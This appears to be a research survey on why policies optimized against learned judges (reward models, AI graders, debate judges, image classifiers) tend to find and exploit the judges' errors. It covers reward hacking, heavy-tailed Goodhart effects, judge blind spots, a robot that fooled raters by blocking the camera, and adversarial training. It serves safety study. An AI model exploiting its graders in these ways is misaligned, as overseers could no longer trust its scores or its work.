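# Adversarial search against learned judges and the advantage it gives a deceiver

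## The argument that search favors the deceiver

AI developers often use one model to grade the work of another, because nobody has time to read millions of words of a software agent's activity. The *judge* is whatever scores or accepts an output, whether an image classifier, a scoring model fitted to human preferences, a language model or a person. The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs and whose training or selection depends on the judge's scores. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems rely on this arrangement and on the hope that honest, correct work will be the policy's easiest way to satisfy the judge. The counterargument is that a policy that searches widely enough will find wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and that retraining the judge does not end the problem.

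In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) claimed that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. A liar has to defend everything it has said, while its opponent needs to expose only one flaw, so they hoped that well-trained debaters would settle on telling the truth. They compared this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch a second champion answer it, follow the game to the end and count the score.

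They also proved an idealized version. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge sees only one answer and no opponent attacks it, the judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes that the judge never errs on the small final step, and the counterargument is against this assumption.

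Their one experiment used a neural network as the judge. The network saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels in turn, and the liar had to commit to a false label beforehand, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Both players searched for their moves with full access to the judge, so the honest player did this well even though the liar could search against a fixed network. The liar won mostly where the judge had a systematic weakness. Its successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, since the judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

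Irving and colleagues called their claim empirical and listed ways it could fail. Human judges might believe what they want to hear, and a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. They also did not propose debate as a fix for a judge's lack of robustness, which they left to other methods. The following year, the theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that misleading arguments let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some kinds of debate.

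### Training against a judge

The usual way to train a policy against a judge is reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. When the judge is an AI model, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Best-of-n* is a simpler method that draws n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the weights.

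Both are forms of search, and researchers often use *KL divergence* to measure how far either has moved the policy from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. It is measured in nats. Zero nats means the policy has not changed, and at 5 nats a typical output is roughly 150 times as probable as it was at the start.

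A *frozen judge* stays the same while the policy trains against it, whereas developers update a *retrained judge*, once or repeatedly, on outputs that fooled it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a frozen judge weaker than the policy to model a future in which each generation of AI systems supervises the training of the next. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes updating the judge and policy together as a way to keep the policy from adapting to a frozen judge's blind spots.

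Researchers need *ground truth*, the correct verdict, to count a judge's errors. They often get it by choosing tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and hiding that check from the policy. When the correct verdict is a score, they call it the "gold" reward. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. *Reward hacking* means raising the judge's score without improving true quality. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which true quality falls as the score keeps rising.

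### The premises

A *deceiver*, in this argument, is any process that gains when the judge accepts a wrong output. The argument runs as follows.

1. The space of possible outputs is vast.
2. A judge of fixed capacity accepts wrong outputs somewhere in that space.
3. Optimization against the judge finds such outputs.
4. Retraining the judge removes the errors found so far, but not the supply of further ones.
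5. So the deceiver keeps an advantage over the judge.

Parts of this argument predate the debate proposal. Research on image classifiers had already identified *adversarial examples*, inputs found by search that a model gets wrong although it does well on ordinary ones. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worried that learned reward functions would have the same weakness. They suggested *adversarial training*, training a model on the adversarial examples found against it, but expected it to address only some kinds of reward hacking. Testing such a defense requires a *fresh attack*, a new search run after the defense is in place. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, stated explicitly that a network whose task is to maximize another network's learned measure of value has an incentive to find and exploit errors in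 that measure.

Recent versions of the argument are broader. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) presents reward hacking as the equilibrium under any finite evaluation system, and recommends widening its coverage instead of trying to eliminate hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind post that accompanied the study of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it.

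### One acceptance in a hundred

A deceiver who submits many wrong outputs succeeds if the judge accepts any one of them. Suppose the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, and the deceiver submits n wrong outputs whose chances of passing are independent. The judge rejects all of them with probability 0.99^n, so at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That probability is 1% for a single output, about 63% for 100 and 99% for 459.

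With a better judge, that success takes more attempts. If the judge accepts a small fraction f of wrong outputs, a search needs about 4.6/f attempts for a 99% chance that at least one is accepted. For a judge that errs once in a million wrong outputs, that is about 4.6 million attempts. Cutting the error rate by a factor of a thousand makes the search a thousand times longer. Whether this favors the deceiver depends on whether making the extra attempts takes fewer resources than improving the judge, which the calculation doesn't show.

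It also assumes that every output is wrong, whereas real policies produce right answers too. Let p be the share of a policy's outputs that are right, T the rate at which the judge accepts right ones and F its false-positive rate. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives as a ceiling on the accuracy of accepted answers. The number of draws does not appear in it. With T at 90% and F at 1%, a policy that is right half the time has about 99% of its accepted answers right. A policy that is right once in a thousand attempts has about 8% right. The judge is the same in both cases, and what ruins the result is the difficulty of the task. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same pattern for computer programs that have to pass a set of tests: the easy tasks yield a correct solution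 within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remain, false positives are more likely. If a false positive costs enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

Independence is the other weak assumption. Asking the judge several times about each answer and taking the majority verdict can make it accept more wrong answers, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows with a constructed example. In the example, 60% of the wrong answers each fool the judge three times out of four, and the rest almost never do. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority over very many checks accepts 60%, because an answer that fools the judge on most checks is almost certain to win the majority. If 40% of all answers are right, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. Repetition averages out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, which are the most useful to a deceiver.

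### What is mathematics and what is observation

Premise 1 follows from counting the possible texts. A text of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^940 possible forms. Almost all of them are gibberish, and a policy may have no practical way to reach the interesting ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a researcher attacking an image classifier can show it any input, while an agent acting in an environment has to bring about the situation that misleads the judge.

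Premise 2 is partly mathematical. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a true reward and its proxy a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected proxy while lowering the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, every pair is hackable except in uninteresting cases, such as when the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them has the same expected value for every policy. It concludes that designers have to restrict either the set of policies or the amount of optimization. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem along with a corrected version of its companion, by which an unhackable, non-equivalent proxy always exists if the set of policies is finite and a mild condition holds. Strictly speaking, networks on real computers fall under the companion theorem, since their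 weights take finitely many values. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who cannot write down the true reward has no obvious way to identify it.

Neither theorem is about a judge's capacity, and premise 2 can fail. For example, a judge that rejects everything never accepts a wrong output, and the rules of Go always correctly determine the winner of a finished game. The premise holds only if the judge is lenient enough to be useful and the task is one whose correct answer the judge cannot reliably compute. Developers also want learned judges most for tasks of this kind.

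Premise 3 is empirical, because training may never reach an error that exists. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model against seven judges in 36 main runs to see which of each judge's known flaws the policy would exploit. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces the offending output and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers measured both rates before training and multiplied them. In all 12 runs with any exploitation, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. The other 24 runs had no exploitation. The researchers had to plant the offending outputs in the policy's earlier training, because the original model almost never produced them. One acceptance was not enough, because the flaws that the policy learned to exploit had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. So 1 − 0.99^n, the chance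 that a deceiver is accepted at least once, overstates the chance that training makes the deception habitual.

The premise holds more easily where the policy already makes plausible mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges and saw acceptance rise wherever it was logged, with no detectable gain in accuracy on held-out problems. Within a family of judges, the larger ones were hacked less. These results fit the premise but also limit it, since how much the deceiver gained depended on the judge.

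Premise 4 is the most contested. Leike and colleagues held that improving the reward model can solve the problem in principle, but called solving it in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions" for their approach. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that developers will eventually lose, because they close loopholes by hand while the optimization power working against them grows exponentially.

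A good reply is that a judge only has to be right about the outputs the current policy produces, and only until the next retraining. A manageable number of corrections may be enough if each one fixes a whole family of errors, but if each fixes little more than a single output, the judge could need more corrections than people can supply. The dispute is then about how quickly errors are found and removed, and premise 5 depends on the same rates. An infinite supply of errors gives the deceiver a lasting advantage only if finding the next one keeps taking less effort than removing it.

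### A deceiver without intent

None of the premises requires a system that wants to deceive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to place its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the people watching rewarded it. Training produced this deception by strengthening whatever earned approval. Best-of-n works in much the same way, except that the policy does not change and selection alone picks out the judge's errors. A system that did intend to fool its judge, and knew something about it, could search more cleverly.

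### FAR.AI's version

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published the fullest early statement of the argument in March 2023. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as judges, that developers use to train or check it. The researchers assumed helpers were exploitable by default. To their knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, and even KataGo, a superhuman Go program, had lost to opponents trained to beat it. They added that the adversary might be no more than "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the routine method for adjusting a network's weights).

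They think the danger depends on how well the main system can exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. They rated the common alignment methods on both factors and called the ratings subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Medium | High | High |
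| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive column accounts for the two high ratings. When the helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system partly for exploiting the helper. Imitation learning only asks the system to match human demonstrations, so it creates little pressure to exploit the helper, but it limits performance to around human level. Iterated distillation and amplification starts from an imitator and strengthens it by letting it consult copies of itself. Such a system's ability is high because it has good information about its own weak points, but it has reason to avoid questions that would make it fail. An auditing tool that inspects a finished model gives no direct training signal, but it still creates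 some pressure if developers abandon or adjust training runs based on its reports.

Debate thus shares the top risk rating with plain reinforcement learning on a reward model. The ratings were based on judgment rather than a comparison of the methods in use, and they do not settle how much an opponent's objections help the judge.

FAR.AI's researchers also estimated when the field would solve adversarial robustness. They gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that an attacker could permanently trick into giving away an extra 10% in a trade would still count.

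They based the 20% on the chance of a sudden insight and the tendency of more capable models to be somewhat more robust. They based the 45% on the money and automated research that transformative AI would bring to the problem. Their precedent was cryptography, where codebreakers beat codemakers for a very long time until ciphers appeared that have withstood decades of attack. They based the 35% on the observation that progress in machine learning tends to improve attacks along with defenses. These were their views in 2023, and they said they were uncertain. Because they put 80% probability on helpers being vulnerable when those helpers would matter most, they were more enthusiastic about alignment methods that tolerate a fallible helper than about trying to build an infallible one.

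## What selection does to an imperfect score

An optimizer keeps the outputs that score highest, so a judge's errors on high-scoring outputs matter more than its errors on ordinary ones. In some simple models, more search keeps improving the selected output, while in others it stops helping or does harm. The models differ mainly in how the judge's errors are distributed.

### Gaussian errors

In a simple model, the judge's score is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value, X is the judge's error, and the two are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 3.24, so the top score among 1,000 outputs averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the top score. The selected output is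 still about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical output, which is 71% of the 3.24 that a perfect judge would achieve.

A worse judge weakens selection without reversing it. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, only a tenth of the top score is true value, and best-of-1,000 finds an output whose true value is about one standard deviation above average. Drawing more samples still helps, but by less and less.

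### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error X larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, e^(at) × P(X > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how this affects selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold t. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average, that X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that V's tail is thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. As t grows, the average true value of the selected outputs then returns to what it would be without selection, even though their scores grow without limit.

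The proof sorts the high-scoring outputs by their true value.

1. If V is very low, X has to exceed even t to make up for it, and this combination is too rare to matter.
2. If V is ordinary, X has to supply nearly the whole score. A heavy tail is almost flat over short distances, so X is about as likely to do this for one ordinary V as for another.
3. If V and X are both moderately large, they can reach t together, but a single huge error is far more common.
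4. If V is itself close to t or above it, it can reach t almost alone, but its thin tail makes this far rarer than a huge error.

Nearly all the high scores therefore come from outputs of ordinary value, and among these a high score carries almost no information about quality.

For example, let the true value V be a standard Gaussian and let the error X follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose chance of exceeding t falls off as 1/t³. The expected true value is about 1 for an output that scores 3, about 0.4 for one that scores 10, and about 0.04 for one that scores 100. A light search therefore raises the expected true value, but a heavier search brings it back down toward zero.

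Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed, because some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Such a policy behaves normally except on rare occasions, when its output gets an extremely high score. Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts. The new policy's average score is about 15 points higher, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might well produce a different one.

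If the error is instead thin-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough makes the expected true value arbitrarily large.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models (networks trained to predict which outputs people prefer). The scores looked roughly Gaussian in most of their samples, and only one model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable under an ordinary language model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A policy that starts near sensible text could not practically reach such text. Many judges also have a maximum score, which rules out heavy tails. But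 the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future rewards might come from sources with heavier tails, such as trading profits.

### Errors that depend on the output

Experiments have found that true quality falls under optimization against reward models. Thin-tailed errors would be reassuring if they were independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because error and quality are dependent.

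Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the Gaussian model to errors that vary with true value. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The expected share of true value in a high score is then

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b and c = 0, the share is one half, as found above. They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive share. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that the judge tends to overrate bad outputs, each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less true value. A large error that favors bad work is enough to cause this, even without a heavy tail.

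Covariance can also fail to reveal the problem. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is again a standard Gaussian, and the judge scores outputs exactly right except for mediocre ones, those whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Its errors on those average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs that score above 6, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs are the most likely to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as zero, but they are still right that these errors cap improvement, whereas independent thin-tailed errors would let it continue without limit.

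The result can be worse when errors are both heavy-tailed and dependent on the true value. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which the true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors mostly occur where it is low. In one version, outputs selected for scoring above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Within this family of examples, thinner-tailed errors make the true value fall faster, because a large error then implies an even lower true value.

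Among the variants of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant call the ordinary overstatement of the winner's quality *regressional* and a failure *extremal* if the relation between measure and goal changes at the extremes. The erratic judge's failure is extremal. The judge's record on typical outputs could look respectable, but that record would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the outputs that a search brings to the top.

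Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a pattern of this kind in real reward models. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have Gaussian scores, with means μ_r and μ_w and standard deviations σ_r and σ_w. Right answers win at first if their mean is higher, but wrong answers win eventually if their scores are more spread out. The lead changes hands at roughly

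n* = exp( (μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 2, it is about 3,000. A judge that separates right from wrong twice as well on average can therefore withstand about 400 times as many samples.

To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems were mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. So the dangerous combination of a lower average and a larger variance for wrong answers occurs with judges that people use.

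### A judge that only accepts or rejects

A yes/no judge gives every accepted answer the same score, so selection cannot favor one accepted answer over another. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. By the earlier formula for accepted answers, more attempts do not change that share.

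*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the chance of ending with a right answer after n attempts if the system picks at random among those the judge accepts. Here it is 0.69 × (1 − 0.74^n), where 0.69 is the chance that an accepted attempt is right and 0.74 is the chance that the judge rejects an attempt. The result is 18% for one attempt, 54% for five, 66% for ten and 69% for twenty. After twenty attempts, the policy has produced at least one right answer 99% of the time, so almost all the remaining errors occur because the judge cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

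The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 31% when every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the policy is right 39% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is still 20%, and with one attempt per task, 31% of accepted answers are still wrong. If it keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer to every task, 53% are wrong, with 15% wrong on the easy tasks and 92% on the hard ones. Retrying raises this share because it adds answers to tasks on which the policy would otherwise have submitted nothing. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for marginal tasks and reports that human experts found more false positives among answers to problems that had needed more attempts.

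Stronger policies need fewer repeated attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that among programs that passed a set of tests, those written by weaker language models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single attempt by a much stronger one, because their accepted programs were right less often than the stronger model's first try.

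Systematic errors that survive repeated checks by one judge can also survive a panel of judges. In the data behind *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

### Why learning differs from filtering

Unlike filtering, training changes which answers the policy produces. This change can help or hurt the judge, and the false-positive rate alone does not determine which.

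Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common form of reinforcement learning that promotes answers scoring above the average for the same question. They assume random errors, so that the judge accepts every right answer with probability T and every wrong one with probability F. Right answers then score higher on average whenever T exceeds F, and each update shifts probability towards them. If w is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

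−η × (T − F)/σ × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. As long as T − F is positive and the policy is sometimes right, w shrinks towards zero. Noise affects how fast this happens but not where it ends. A policy trained against the judge above would therefore pass the filter's ceiling of 69% and approach 100%.

In their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, accuracy rose when T − F was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy's best score on unit tests was 0.892 when 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones received the wrong verdict, and still 0.869 when both rates were 30%, though each setting had only one or two runs.

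Now suppose that the 10% false-positive rate comes from a judge that always accepts one recognizable kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the starting policy's wrong answers, and always rejects the rest. With a filter, 31% of accepted answers would still be wrong, but training does much worse. The policy that best balances the judge's reward against KL divergence multiplies the starting probability of each kind of answer by e^(s × average reward) and rescales the results to add up to one, where s is the strength of optimization and increases as the KL penalty weakens.

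| Strength s | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, one blind spot | False-positive rate, one blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 59% | 91% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 25% | nearly 100% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 4% | nearly 100% |

The judge with the blind spot stays the same throughout the table. Its false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy produces, so it rises as training moves those answers into the region the judge accepts. Accuracy rises at first because the policy also drops the wrong answers that the judge rejects. It falls later because the judge accepts blind-spot answers every time and right answers only 90% of the time. If the judge accepted every right answer, training would not favor blind-spot answers over right ones, and accuracy would level off at 71%. The exploit takes over completely because the judge rejects some good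 work, which is usually the less worrying error.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of training against imperfect automatic judges and reached a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though in some setups they also lowered final accuracy. Errors that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first. The review describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 85.6% after training against a clean judge and 0.6% when the judge also accepted any answer containing a particular word. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time, because correct answers earned more reward.

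The policy also has to reach the blind spot, as the experiments of Lyu, Zhao and Qin showed. In the formula above, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and one that starts very rare needs a lot of optimization to become common. This may explain the results of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). *Leaky* followed training against test suites that were naturally too weak, rather than deliberately flawed. The share of false positives did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it declined. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that inspecting the tests beforehand could have identified. A policy that starts with sensible programs may have few systematic tricks within reach, at least in runs of that length. With language-model judges, however, researchers have measured rising false-positive rates.

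### How much a designer would have to specify

The models so far take the judge's errors as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a designer must put into a judge to make it safe against an extremely capable optimizer.

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer has a true reward function over *outcomes*, which can be entire histories of what happens after the agent acts. This function is too complex to write down, so the designer supplies a proxy, such as a network trained on human choices. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes each policy leads to and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

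Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baseline agents. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained control network that falls over and lies there. The second knows the environment perfectly and maximizes an unrelated reward function, which makes it far more dangerous because it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold between the values of these two results and call anything below it catastrophic.

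*Mutual information* measures how many bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least that many bits. The theorem gives a lower bound on this number for any proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first comes up heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the average value of optimizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. D grows as the second probability approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and are unrelated to what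 the agent can bring about.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. The outcomes are divided at random into L groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent picks that group's outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know in advance which group will be attainable, so the top-ranked outcome in nearly every group has to be good. Getting it right in one group takes about D bits, and there are L = 1/p groups. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another.

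If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin comes up heads once in a thousand tosses, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer must provide for millions or billions of contingencies. But D grows only logarithmically as good outcomes become rarer. For D to reach a terabyte, the second coin would have to come up heads less than once in 2^(10 trillion) tosses. That could be true if an outcome is an exact stream of future data and nearly every stream is bad. It is much less plausible if safety depends on a few broad features of the world.

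Real judges violate the independence assumption more clearly than the others. A person or a trained network that learns that one outcome is terrible can infer that similar outcomes are too. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells, with equal rewards within a cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of a cell. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. The reply is that a cell can be broad. If one cell contains every future in which the power grid keeps running, a capable agent can almost certainly reach it, and 1/p is close to 1. The dispute is over whether the designer's preferences group outcomes into cells that broad.

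The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose any available behavior, whereas a trained policy starts from behavior that people already find sensible. Marklund and colleagues address this case in a separate result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies available without any information and can move away from them under a KL penalty. If those policies are not all equally good, then however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimization that improves on the starting point. The proof uses a proxy that adds independent Gaussian noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Under very light optimization of this proxy, true value rises in proportion to how much the starting policies differ in quality.

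This supports limiting an agent's capabilities instead of trying to perfect its judge. But the guarantee is weak, because the improvement may be tiny, the theorem does not determine how much optimization is right, and the convenient kind of noise is independent, unlike the noise in real judges. Marklund and colleagues note that their theory covers only a fixed objective, and that a designer who keeps giving feedback while the agent acts would have less to specify in advance.

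For best-of-n, one can try to estimate the right amount of search. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the tasks where oversampling did harm, and it used fewer samples. On the other tasks it did not improve accuracy. The rule does not require known correct answers, but it does require the higher-scoring group to be the correct one, and a judge with a systematic blind spot can score the wrong group higher.

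## Image classifiers and the limits of adversarial training

Image classification has the longest record of attempts to train away a judge's exploitable errors. The judge is a network that labels pictures, and the deceiver is a search for small changes to a picture that make the network label it wrongly. Researchers assume that a barely visible change leaves the correct label unchanged, so they don't need to relabel the altered pictures. They have tested classifiers this way since 2013, and much of this work has used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

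### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search used the network's gradients, which measure how its error responds to a change in each pixel. It succeeded on every picture they tried, with every network they studied, and people could hardly see the changes. One well-known network labeled a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

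Random changes did much less damage than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. A judge can therefore do well on noisy inputs and still fail under a directed search. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the errors did not depend only on the details of one training run.

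Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the problem to networks' largely linear behavior. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so thousands of invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the output. This explanation also led to a one-step attack fast enough to use during training.

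### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let x be a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ a change to the picture and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training then tries to solve

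min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the worst allowed change to each picture. The outer minimum is the defender's, finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm. On CIFAR-10, S usually lets each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

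Training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random starting point within S.
2. Change each picture in several small steps that raise the loss, without leaving S. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for CIFAR-10.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures, using their original labels.
4. Repeat with new pictures and new attacks on the updated network.

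The judge thus gets corrections for newly found errors at every training step. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. In practice the search finds only local maxima. To check how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly and had no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. But this result doesn't rule out rare, isolated points where the network fails badly.

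Adversarial training worked well on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% on ordinary pictures and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. An undefended network gets about 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and essentially none under attack, so adversarial training removed a large share of the exploitable errors, but the trained network still misclassified more than half of the pictures under attack.

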